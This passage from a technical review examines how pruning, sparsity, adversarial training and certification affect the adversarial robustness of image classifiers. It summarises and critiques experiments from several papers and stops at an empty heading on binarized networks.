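In their experiments, a small ReLU network took the projected data as input. On digits, under FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the two projections performed about equally well at small budgets, but accuracy declined more slowly with sparse PCA at larger ones. Sparse PCA's advantage was clearer on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, so something other than their bound must explain the $\ell_2$ benefit.

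### Predictions for pruned networks

These theories agree most on unstructured pruning and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In the linear formula, the within-row term of Barsbey and colleagues, and the sparse-projection certificates, scattered zeros can lower sensitivity as long as the network keeps most of its margin and retraining does not restore the lost weight norm. The theories do not agree on $\ell_2$ attacks. Guo and colleagues expect sparsity to make deep networks more robust, but the sparsity term in their theorem is negligible at realistic sizes, and zeros do not by themselves lower sensitivity in the linear formula or the spectral bound.

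Structured sparsity should be riskier. If a few neurons or singular values gain the weight that the others lose, sensitivity rises under both norms. If pruning only removes weak neurons and leaves the rest unchanged, the layer norms do not rise, so any loss of robustness must come from a smaller margin.

Networks are expected to lose robustness at extreme sparsity, and the proposed causes are too little capacity, poor conditioning and concentrated weights. Distinguishing these causes requires measuring the margin, layer norms and singular values before pruning and after retraining, because all three could produce the same curve of robustness against sparsity.

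## Sparsity experiments on normally trained networks under attack

The simplest way to test these predictions is to train a network on clean images, prune it in steps, and attack it after each step. This shows the sparsity at which robustness changes but rarely explains why, because few experimenters also measured margins or layer norms.

### Robustness rises and then falls

Guo and colleagues trained ten copies of each network and pruned each copy in rounds. Each round set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained the others, so sparsity reached 33% after one round, 70% after three and 98% after ten. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they used a VGG-like network and a 32-layer ResNet.

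They ran two attacks under each norm. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks were FGSM and randomized FGSM, which takes a random step before the gradient step. For these they reported accuracy at a fixed budget, 0.1 on digits. The $\ell_2$ attacks were DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the image, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats. Carlini-Wagner uses an optimizer to search for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. For both $\ell_2$ attacks they reported the average length of the perturbation needed, so a higher number means a more robust network.

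In linear classifiers, pruning improved robustness only by the $\ell_\infty$ measure. The $\ell_2$ distance began to shrink slightly in the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001 under DeepFool for a classifier that separates 1s from 7s. In the deep networks, both measures rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell.

Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made the activations sparse instead of the weights. They penalized the absolute size of the activations during training and measured the share of zeros among the neurons that feed the last layer.

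| Network | Zero activations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Mean $\ell_2$ distance (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 98% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

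This evidence is weak for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because a network can resist FGSM without resisting PGD. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, an unpublished 2018 study by Wang and colleagues found pruned networks more vulnerable to FGSM than dense ones. The evidence is stronger for $\ell_2$ attacks, because the Carlini-Wagner attack is iterative and Guo and colleagues report the same trend under it.

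Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, repeated the experiment with 40-step PGD instead of FGSM. They halved the remaining weights in each round, trained to convergence between rounds, and attacked every pruned network with full knowledge of its weights. They combined four architectures, nine pruning methods and three norms. For the third norm, $\ell_0$, which counts the pixels an attacker changes, they used the Brendel-Bethge attack. This attack starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

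The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after global magnitude pruning of individual weights. All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Dense | 50% sparsity | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.5/255 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 42.8 |
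| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 1/255 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| Brendel-Bethge, 120 pixels | 33.9 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 13.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_2$ budget 25 | 21.6 | 24.3 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 9.2 |

The loss of robustness at high sparsity is much better established than the gain at moderate sparsity. Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images per ResNet-18, so the three-point gain at 50% sparsity under the larger PGD budget amounts to about eight images. The 19-point loss at 93.75% sparsity is far too large to be noise. The attack budgets were also small. At 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the dense network had already lost more than half of its accuracy.

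### Robustness falls before clean accuracy

At 93.75% sparsity, the ResNet-18 classified clean images slightly better than the dense network, but its accuracy under PGD at 1/255 had fallen by more than half. Someone choosing the sparsity by clean accuracy alone would have seen no reason to prune less.

Guo and colleagues had noticed the same thing, especially in the $\ell_2$ distances, and checked it on sparse networks from earlier pruning work by two of the same researchers. A LeNet-5 at 99.07% sparsity had 67.9% accuracy under FGSM and a mean $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example of 1.74, compared with 78.9% and 2.72 for its dense version. They therefore warn against "over-pruning".

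Their second published network, a LeNet-300-100 at 98.21% sparsity, was more accurate under FGSM than its dense version (38.2% against 26.6%), but its mean $\ell_2$ distance was shorter (1.11 against 1.39). The linear theory predicts such a split, but FGSM may also have missed adversarial examples that a stronger $\ell_\infty$ attack would have found. These data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Each comparison also involves just one sparse network and one dense one.

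### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters, whole layers, or both, and argued that pruning could serve as a defence. They pruned CIFAR-10 networks once, fine-tuned them on clean images for 200 epochs, and compared them with the unpruned originals. The pruning was mild, removing 10% of the filters in their ResNet-56 experiment.

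Removing filters from ResNet-56 raised accuracy by 3.68 points under FGSM at 8/255, 0.60 points on clean images, 2.76 points on images with a black square over the centre, and 1.58 points on corrupted images. Removing layers gave slightly smaller gains. The other architectures did less well. Filter pruning added only 0.64 points under FGSM for MobileNetV2, and VGG16 lost 2.21 points. Removing both filters and layers from ResNet-56 lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 4.13 points.

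Several of Jordao and Pedrini's own results suggest that pruning was not the main cause of the gains under FGSM. They also trained the pruned ResNet-56 architecture from new random weights on two schedules of different lengths, and the resulting networks beat the dense network under FGSM by 1.64 and 3.64 points. The two schedules thus differed by two points on the same architecture, which is more than half of the gain they credit to pruning. One of the networks trained from scratch also did almost as well as the fine-tuned one, so the gain hardly depended on starting from the dense network's trained weights.

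Jordao and Pedrini's transfer attacks have a similar problem. FGSM images computed on the dense ResNet-56 left its pruned version with 32.7% accuracy, and images computed on the pruned network left the dense one with 33.9%. Each network resisted the other's adversarial examples about equally well, as one would expect of any two networks that differ somewhat. Jordao and Pedrini, however, count it as a benefit of pruning that the pruned network's 32.7% exceeds the 25.3% that remained when the attack used its own gradients.

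They also removed single filters without fine-tuning. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM while clean accuracy dropped by no more than one point. The share was 8% when they allowed no drop in clean accuracy. These percentages count every gain, however small, so they give little indication of how much robustness a defender could obtain.

The biggest difficulty is the attack, because FGSM takes only one gradient step. At 8/255, the dense ResNet-56 kept 21.6% accuracy under FGSM and the pruned one 25.3%. Barsbey and colleagues attacked a normally trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets. It kept 11.1% accuracy at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and none at 8/255. A ResNet-56 may behave differently, but a strong attack at 8/255 would probably leave both the dense and the pruned network with no accuracy.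 Jordao and Pedrini's gains show that mild filter pruning makes some networks slightly harder to fool with one gradient step.

Merkle and colleagues also pruned filters and attacked the pruned networks with PGD. As with weight pruning, robustness stayed roughly stable at moderate compression and dropped at higher levels. Clean accuracy fell at much lower compression with filter pruning than with weight pruning. With global magnitude pruning at 16-fold compression, the ResNet-18 kept 66.6% clean accuracy after filter pruning and 86.0% after weight pruning.

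Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, they found filter-pruned networks consistently more robust than the others, and often more robust than the dense network. They offer no firm explanation. The attack may not have worked well. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by 1/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.5. PGD reduced the dense ResNet-18 to 34.8% accuracy with changes of at most 1/255 per value, but the Carlini-Wagner attack left 61.9% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 10. If both budgets use the same 0-to-1 scale and the images had that size, the $\ell_2$ attack missed many adversarial examples well within its budget. The apparent advantage of filter pruning under $\ell_2$ would then need testing with a stronger attack.

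### Compressible networks with controlled weights

Barsbey and colleagues tested the effect of concentrated weights separately from pruning. They controlled the overall size of the weights and, in most experiments, attacked unpruned networks that differed in compressibility. Their results therefore describe the robustness lost by making a network easy to prune, before any pruning.

The first experiment used a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. A penalty on the sum of the singular values concentrated the weight matrix in fewer directions, and rescaling after every training step kept the matrix's Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, the network tolerated heavier compression, but its accuracy under attack dropped sharply. In line with the mechanism the theory proposes, the adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and changed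 the hidden layer more, relative to its response to the clean image.

Attacks found these directions in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10. In this compressible network, 100 perturbations concentrated on a few singular directions, while in an ordinary network they spread across all 20 leading ones. On one example image, PGD settled on a dominant direction within six steps. An attack that could only query the network's output scores also reached the dominant directions, but took about 200 steps.

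For the larger experiments, Barsbey and colleagues attacked with AutoPGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. They cut the usual attack budgets to a quarter for normally trained networks, because full-strength attacks remove nearly all accuracy and leave no visible differences. They made neurons compressible with group lasso, which penalizes the length of each neuron's weight vector and pushes entire neurons towards zero. They made layers low-rank by building them as products of smaller matrices.

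In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, robust accuracy fell steadily as either kind of compressibility rose. Clean accuracy also changed, but the ratio of robust to clean accuracy fell as well. ResNet-18 followed the same trend, as did VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide ResNet on SVHN street-number images. On ResNet-18, the result held under FGSM, Square Attack and the full AutoAttack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

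The most striking results came from transformers. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks with increasing group-lasso penalties. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the robust accuracy of a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN fell from 38.4% to 8.3%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.3% to 11.1% robust accuracy and lost more clean accuracy, going from 92.0% to 82.9%. Its robust accuracy dropped sharply between penalties of 0.005 and 0.01, from 36.9% to 21.9%.

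They repeated the test on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned it on captioned photographs with the same kind of penalty, then had it classify ImageNet images, which they had not fine-tuned it to do. Its robust accuracy fell as the penalty increased.

Controlling the weight norm matters because ordinary group lasso shrinks the weights as well as concentrating them. A ResNet-18 trained with group lasso became more robust at very low penalties and then less robust as the penalty increased. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the gain to smaller weights and the later loss to concentration. This might also explain part of the rise and fall in pruned networks, but checking would require measuring their layer norms. Smaller weights cannot fully explain the initial gain. ResNet-18 and the wide ResNet also gained slightly under a penalty that ignored the scale of the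 weights, though VGG16 did not.

Barsbey and colleagues also added a penalty on individual weights, which produces scattered zeros, to the small digit network. The penalty offset the damage that group lasso did to $\ell_\infty$ robustness but did not help low-rank layers under $\ell_2$ attacks. This fits their bound, in which sparsity within a neuron's weights lowers sensitivity only under $\ell_\infty$. Their findings on structured compressibility therefore do not contradict the gains Guo and colleagues saw after moderate unstructured pruning.

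### Adversarial training, transfer learning and universal perturbations

Barsbey and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially, using PGD examples for half of each batch, and tested them at the full budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. All of these networks were more robust than their normally trained counterparts, but their robust accuracy still fell as compressibility rose, and the relative drop was about as large as theirs.

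The weakness also carried over to new tasks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with increasing neuron sparsity, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10. Networks that were more compressible after the CIFAR-100 training were less robust on CIFAR-10, even though the new layer was trained without the sparsity penalty. A developer who reuses a compressible pretrained network could therefore inherit the weakness without compressing anything.

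A test of universal perturbations compared two groups of fully connected networks that had been made more sensitive. One group had more concentrated neurons at a fixed Frobenius norm, and the other had larger Frobenius norms and no penalty. Both groups became more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but only the networks with concentrated neurons also became more vulnerable to universal perturbations. The result held for ResNet-18. Training ResNet-18 against universal perturbations evened out the sizes of its dominant neurons far more than standard adversarial training did.

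This comparison is the best evidence that concentration itself does harm, since it separates the effect of concentrating weights from that of their size. It doesn't measure how much harm ordinary pruning does, because pruning also lowers the weight norm, which Barsbey and colleagues held fixed.

### Pruning the compressible networks

In one set of experiments, Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, comparing a baseline with a network made compressible by group lasso. Without pruning, the baseline was more accurate on both clean and attacked images, and the compressible network never reached the baseline's unpruned accuracy. But as they removed more filters, the baseline's accuracy collapsed, while the compressible network stayed considerably more accurate. A developer who has to remove many filters may therefore still prefer the compressible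 network.

When the baseline was pruned and then fine-tuned, robust accuracy fell much faster with sparsity than clean accuracy did, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples. This agrees with the results of Merkle and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 was also retrained after each pruning step and kept its clean accuracy while losing its robustness.

Barsbey and colleagues removed filters until every layer had lost the same share of its total filter norm, rather than the same share of its filters. This removes fewer filters from layers whose norm is spread evenly. During training, they also penalized differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer, so that no single filter dominated. With these two changes, clean and robust accuracy fell less under pruning. A further penalty, which discouraged the strong directions of consecutive layers from lining up, also improved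 the robustness of compressible networks.

They found a related pattern in two existing methods for robust structured pruning, HARP and grouped kernel pruning. Both produced networks whose layers had smaller $\ell_\infty$ norms than those produced by ordinary structured pruning, although neither method is designed to control these norms. Grouped kernel pruning uses no adversarial training, so adversarial training cannot account for its smaller norms.

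## Sparsity experiments on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to about 50% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, so adversarially trained networks have much more robustness to lose from pruning. They also overfit far more than normally trained networks, which pruning might reduce.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training too long lowers robust test accuracy in adversarial training, though it rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with 10-step PGD at 8/255 and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept dropping. They call this robust overfitting.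 Robust accuracy also fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and, at a budget of 4/255, from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet.

Early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, was the simplest remedy and the most effective on its own. With 1,000 training images held out, it gave a ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy. Standard regularizers did worse when training ran to the end. Cutout, which masks part of each image, gave 51.2%, and an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, gave 47.0%. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave 59.8%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

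Robust overfitting complicates comparisons between methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, had seemed a substantial advance over plain PGD training. But when Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training early, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES on the same architecture. Similarly, a sparse network that beats a dense one at the end of training may only be overfitting less, which stopping the dense network early could also achieve. To show that sparsity adds robustness, an experiment needs a sparse network that beats a dense one that was stopped early or regularized well.

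### Robust Bird and Flying Bird

Sparsity could reduce overfitting because a network with fewer free weights has less capacity to memorize attacked training images. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two methods of training sparse networks.

Robust Bird finds a fixed mask early and cheaply:

1. Train the dense network on clean images. After each epoch, compute the mask that magnitude pruning would give at the target sparsity.
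2. Measure the share of positions in which this mask differs from the previous epoch's. Stop once the last few differences are all below 0.1.
3. Return the remaining weights to their starting values and train only this sparse network adversarially, for 200 epochs.

Flying Bird has no separate search phase, and its mask changes during adversarial training:

1. Start from a random mask at the target sparsity.
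2. Every 2,000 training steps, delete the smallest of the active weights and activate an equal number of deleted ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. The new weights start at zero.
3. Begin by replacing 50% of the active weights at each update, and reduce this share gradually as training proceeds.

A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It prunes more when the gap between training and validation robustness keeps growing and restores more weights when the validation loss stops improving, so the stated sparsity is only its starting point. At a nominal 80%, it needs about half as many operations per image as Flying Bird, so it probably ends up sparser.

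Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Most comparisons used 80% or 90% sparsity, with further tests at 40%, 60% and 95%. All training used 10-step PGD at 8/255. They reported results for both the network with the best robust accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images and the network from the last epoch. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images.

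The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, in percent, with the gap in percentage points. The "small dense" networks are unpruned but have as few weights as the sparse ones.

| Network | Sparsity | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 51.10 | 43.61 | 81.15 | 38.82 |
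| Small dense | size of 80% | 49.04 | 44.18 | 76.64 | 21.68 |
| Robust Bird | 80% | 50.18 | 46.10 | 78.46 | 23.37 |
| Flying Bird | 80% | 51.62 | 46.37 | 80.55 | 28.90 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.70 | 47.51 | 80.74 | 23.89 |
| Small dense | size of 90% | 46.81 | 45.48 | 77.13 | 13.86 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09 | 46.56 | 77.96 | 16.62 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97 | 48.10 | 79.62 | 20.07 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88 | 49.27 | 79.95 | 15.16 |

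At the last epoch, every sparse network in the table beats the dense one, by up to 5.7 points. Sparsity clearly reduces robust overfitting here. If the gap refers to the last epoch, robust accuracy on the training images was about 82% for the dense network and about 64% for Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity. The sparse network fitted the training images much less closely but did better on new ones.

A network can have a small gap simply because it fits the training data badly. The small dense network at the 90% size has a smaller gap than any sparse network in the table, but its best robust accuracy is 4.3 points below that of the full dense network. At equal size, the sparse networks are more robust than the small dense ones, so robustness depends on how the weights are arranged as well as how many there are.

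How the pruned weights are distributed across layers seems to matter most. Chen and colleagues also tested random masks that used a formula to set each layer's sparsity. At 80% sparsity, these reached 51.12% robust accuracy at their best epoch, compared with 49.32% for plain random pruning and 50.18% for Robust Bird. Robust Bird's search for important weights therefore did not beat random selection with sensible layer sparsities. The Robust Bird results did show that the mask need not come from a robust network. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, masks from clean training gave 25.83% robust accuracy, and masks from PGD training gave 25.34%.

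### Sparse networks against early-stopped dense ones

At the best epoch, most of the advantage disappears. Flying Bird+ beats the dense ResNet-18 by 0.60 points at 80% sparsity but trails it by 0.22 points at 90%. Robust Bird trails at both levels. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about one point either way for a single accuracy near 50%, so the 0.60-point gain is weak evidence of a real difference.

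Results under AutoAttack at 80% sparsity are similar. On CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ has 44.09% robust accuracy at the last epoch, against 41.59% for the dense network. At the best epoch, the dense network has 47.41%, Flying Bird 47.55% and Flying Bird+ 47.06%. On CIFAR-100, all three sparse methods are slightly behind the dense network at the best epoch, with Flying Bird+ at 22.90% against 23.16%. On Tiny-ImageNet under PGD, Flying Bird+ is 3.4 points ahead of the dense network at the last epoch and 0.5 points behind at the best epoch.

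The reduction in overfitting also depends on the architecture. On WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity shrank the generalization gap from 52.60 to 46.73 points but did not improve robust test accuracy at the end of training (46.82%, against 46.83% for the dense network). This may be because the remaining fifth of the network is still large enough to overfit.

Early stopping is not the strongest form of regularization, so Chen and colleagues also combined Flying Bird+ with knowledge distillation and stochastic weight averaging. Distillation trains the network to match another network's outputs, and stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points in training. The paper reports that Flying Bird+ added some robust accuracy on top of these methods. This is the most direct evidence that sparsity can help a well-regularized network, but it covers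 only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The results strongly support sparsity as a remedy for an overfitted network. In an early-stopped network, sparsity mainly reduces the network's size while keeping almost the same robustness. Sparsity also reduces the computation needed for training. Chen and colleagues calculate that Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity needs about 16% of the operations of dense training, but ordinary hardware would achieve only part of that reduction because the zeroed weights are scattered.

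### Pruning before and after adversarial training

The idea that pruning might help adversarially trained networks is older than the discovery of robust overfitting. *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, an unpublished 2018 workshop submission, also covered PGD training, but according to Pavlitska and colleagues, its experimental evidence was not solid enough. Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD and pruned it. With less than half of the weights removed, the network was slightly more accurate and slightly more robust than the dense one. With 80% to 94% removed, it was still more robust but less accurate on clean images.

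The 2018 results are difficult to interpret. In the same review, Pavlitska and colleagues also report that robustness fell before clean accuracy as compression increased, and that Wang, Ding and colleagues concluded that their training procedures could not produce a network that was both highly robust and heavily pruned. It is unclear how these findings fit with the higher robustness at 80% to 94%. The dense baseline may have been overfitted, since Rice and colleagues described the problem only two years later.

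In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained dense networks, pruned them in one step and retrained them adversarially. They evaluated the networks with 100-step PGD at 8/255 and reported each at the point where the sum of its clean and robust accuracy was highest. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 49.40% robust accuracy before pruning. After global magnitude pruning, it had 46.56% at 30% sparsity, 49.64% at 60% and 47.09% at 90%. The three-point rise between 30% and 60% sparsity suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

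The effect of pruning on robustness depended on how much spare capacity the network had. On Tiny-ImageNet, global pruning to 90% sparsity raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 14.43% to 17.26%. On CIFAR-10, the same pruning lowered the robust accuracy of a compact DenseNet from 44.26% to 36.85% and its clean accuracy by 11 points.

Wang and colleagues explain the gains with an $\ell_p$-norm version of the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound. They set $p = 0$, which turns the norm into a count of nonzero weights, and infer that networks with fewer nonzero weights are more robust. But their theorem covers only $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$, so it does not support this step. They also infer that weights closer to zero reduce sensitivity, which is valid for the bound, but like Guo and colleagues they leave out the margin.

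Wang and colleagues also looked for lottery tickets under adversarial training, with only one epoch of training before each round of pruning. On CIFAR-10, tickets at 80% sparsity reached 48.19% robust accuracy for ResNet-18, 1.2 points below the dense network, and 45.16% for VGG16, 0.5 points above it. At 95% sparsity, both networks lost more than four points. An earlier study had found no such tickets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its pruning every layer separately, which can turn small layers into bottlenecks.

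Their main proposal, inverse weights inheritance, uses a ticket to train a better dense network:

1. Find a ticket as above and train it adversarially for 120 epochs.
2. Copy its weights into the matching positions of the full network, and give all other positions their original random values.
3. Train the full network adversarially for another 45 epochs, or until the validation loss stops improving.

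With a ticket at 80% sparsity, the full VGG16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.68% to 47.38%, and its clean accuracy rose from 78.57% to 81.21%. ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose less, from 49.40% to 50.30%. On CIFAR-100, the largest gains were about one percentage point or less. Wang and colleagues found that the weights of the resulting networks were closer to zero than those of ordinary dense networks.

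These networks are dense, so the gains show that a sparse phase can be a useful start to training, not that a sparse network is more robust than a dense one. Wang and colleagues also tried and failed to make large networks sparse with a penalty during training, which agrees with the poor result of the $\ell_1$ penalty in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

### Network size and robust accuracy

Smaller networks are generally not more robust, even if removing weights reduces overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained wide ResNets of many widths and found robust overfitting at every width, but the widest networks had higher best and final robust accuracy than narrower ones. Training too long and having too many weights are therefore separate issues, even though both give a network more opportunity to memorize its data.

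Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size on a much larger scale. They trained wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, made by image generators. With perfect artificial images, the loss follows

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

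where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More weights reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither can reduce $E$. This loss combines clean and robust performance. For a given amount of computation, the best strategy is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The dense ResNet-18 of Chen and colleagues reached 47.41% without extra data, so scale and data add far more robustness than sparsity does in any of the experiments above. However, the fitted scaling laws level off near 90%. In a small test with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that attacks change about a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fits.

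When training computation is limited, a smaller network can be more robust than a larger one. The previous record network had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% because it could train on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

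Developers can therefore also obtain a small robust network by training a smaller dense one on more data. Chen and colleagues did not test this option, because they trained their small dense networks on the same images as the sparse networks, for the same 200 epochs. The scaling experiments do not settle the matter for sparse networks either, because they included only dense networks. A ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity also has only about 1.1 million weights, well below the smallest network in those experiments.

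### Certified robustness after pruning

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network is robust on a given image. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The true robust accuracy is between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Pruning can therefore raise verified accuracy by making the network more robust or by making its robustness easier to prove.

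*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes why pruning can make robustness easier to prove. A simple verifier passes a range of possible values through each layer. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and each input can vary by 0.1 either way. The neuron's output can then vary by 0.1 either way, which is the sum of the absolute weights times 0.1. Deleting the two smallest weights reduces this to 0.08. Narrower ranges leave fewer "unstable" ReLU units, whose input could be either positive or negative. The verifier has to examine both cases for each such unit or use a loose approximation.

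Li and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10, and pruned it over 16 rounds, resetting the weights each time. They ran the verifier on 200 test images per dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, a dense network adversarially trained with single-step attacks reached 68.6% accuracy under attack but only 1.5% verified accuracy. Magnitude pruning to 97% sparsity raised verified accuracy to 23.5%, but lowered accuracy under attack to 55.4% and clean accuracy from 82.4% to 62.2%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 1.5% and 68.6% for the dense network and between 23.5% and 55.4% for the pruned one. The verifier took 279 seconds per image on the dense network, close to its time limit, and 135 seconds on the pruned one, so most of the gain in verified accuracy may come from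 the pruned network being easier to verify.

The results are more convincing for certified training, which optimizes a provable bound directly. Magnitude pruning to 87% sparsity raised verified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1% and clean accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0%, averaged over five training runs. With an added penalty on unstable units, Li and colleagues reached 51.2% verified and 62.2% clean accuracy. At 8/255, magnitude pruning alone gained half a point, or one image out of 200. Li and colleagues also verified the networks from all pruning rounds and reported the best one, which favours pruning because there was only one dense network.

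Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, make a stronger theoretical claim for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The attacker alters what the system observes, and the certificate limits how much reward this can cost. The limit is proportional to

$$\tilde L = \prod_{\ell} \min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1 \|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\},$$

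multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Here $\|W_\ell\|_1$ and $\|W_\ell\|_\infty$ are the largest column and row sums of absolute weights. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these quantities, so pruning can never loosen the certificate.

The title overstates this theorem, because a network's actual sensitivity can rise when the certificate tightens. For example, a layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41. Deleting the −1 raises the spectral norm to 1.62 but lowers the layer's factor in $\tilde L$ from 2 to 1.73. The certificate also bounds only the reward lost to attack, so a network pruned until its output no longer depends on its observations would have a perfect certificate but might earn very little reward.

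Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that further training can enlarge the remaining weights and loosen the certificate again. They also give a separate bound that adds the reward lost through pruning to the reward lost through the attack. In experiments on three simulated robots, with training that penalized changes in behaviour under altered observations, moderate sparsity raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the reward earned without attack.

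## Attacks on low-precision networks and the problem of gradient masking

Pruned networks have usable gradients, so an attacker can run PGD on them directly, although weak attacks have made some look more robust than they are. Rounding in low-precision networks removes the gradients, so these networks resisted early attacks well. Researchers then had to find out how much of this resistance was real.

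### Why rounding hinders gradient attacks

Suppose a layer rounds activations between 0 and 1 to 2 bits, so the only possible values are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. An activation of 0.40 becomes 0.33, and so does any activation within 0.03 of it. An activation of 0.49 also becomes 0.33, but adding 0.03 turns it into 0.67, a jump eleven times as large as the change. The exact gradient is therefore zero even when a small change to the input would flip the prediction.

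Attackers get around this in the same way as trainers, with the straight-through estimator. For a stored weight $w$ that the network replaces with its sign $w_b$, the usual form is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial C}{\partial w_b}\cdot \mathbf{1}_{|w| \le 1},$$

where $C$ is the loss and the last factor is 1 if $w$ lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The same rule applies to binarized activations. It supplies a gradient, but the gradient belongs to a smoother function than the one the network computes. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, argued that this makes gradient attacks less effective and proposed a combinatorial search instead. Their attack worked on small digit classifiers but needs too much computation for large networks.

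### Binarized networks with oversized scores

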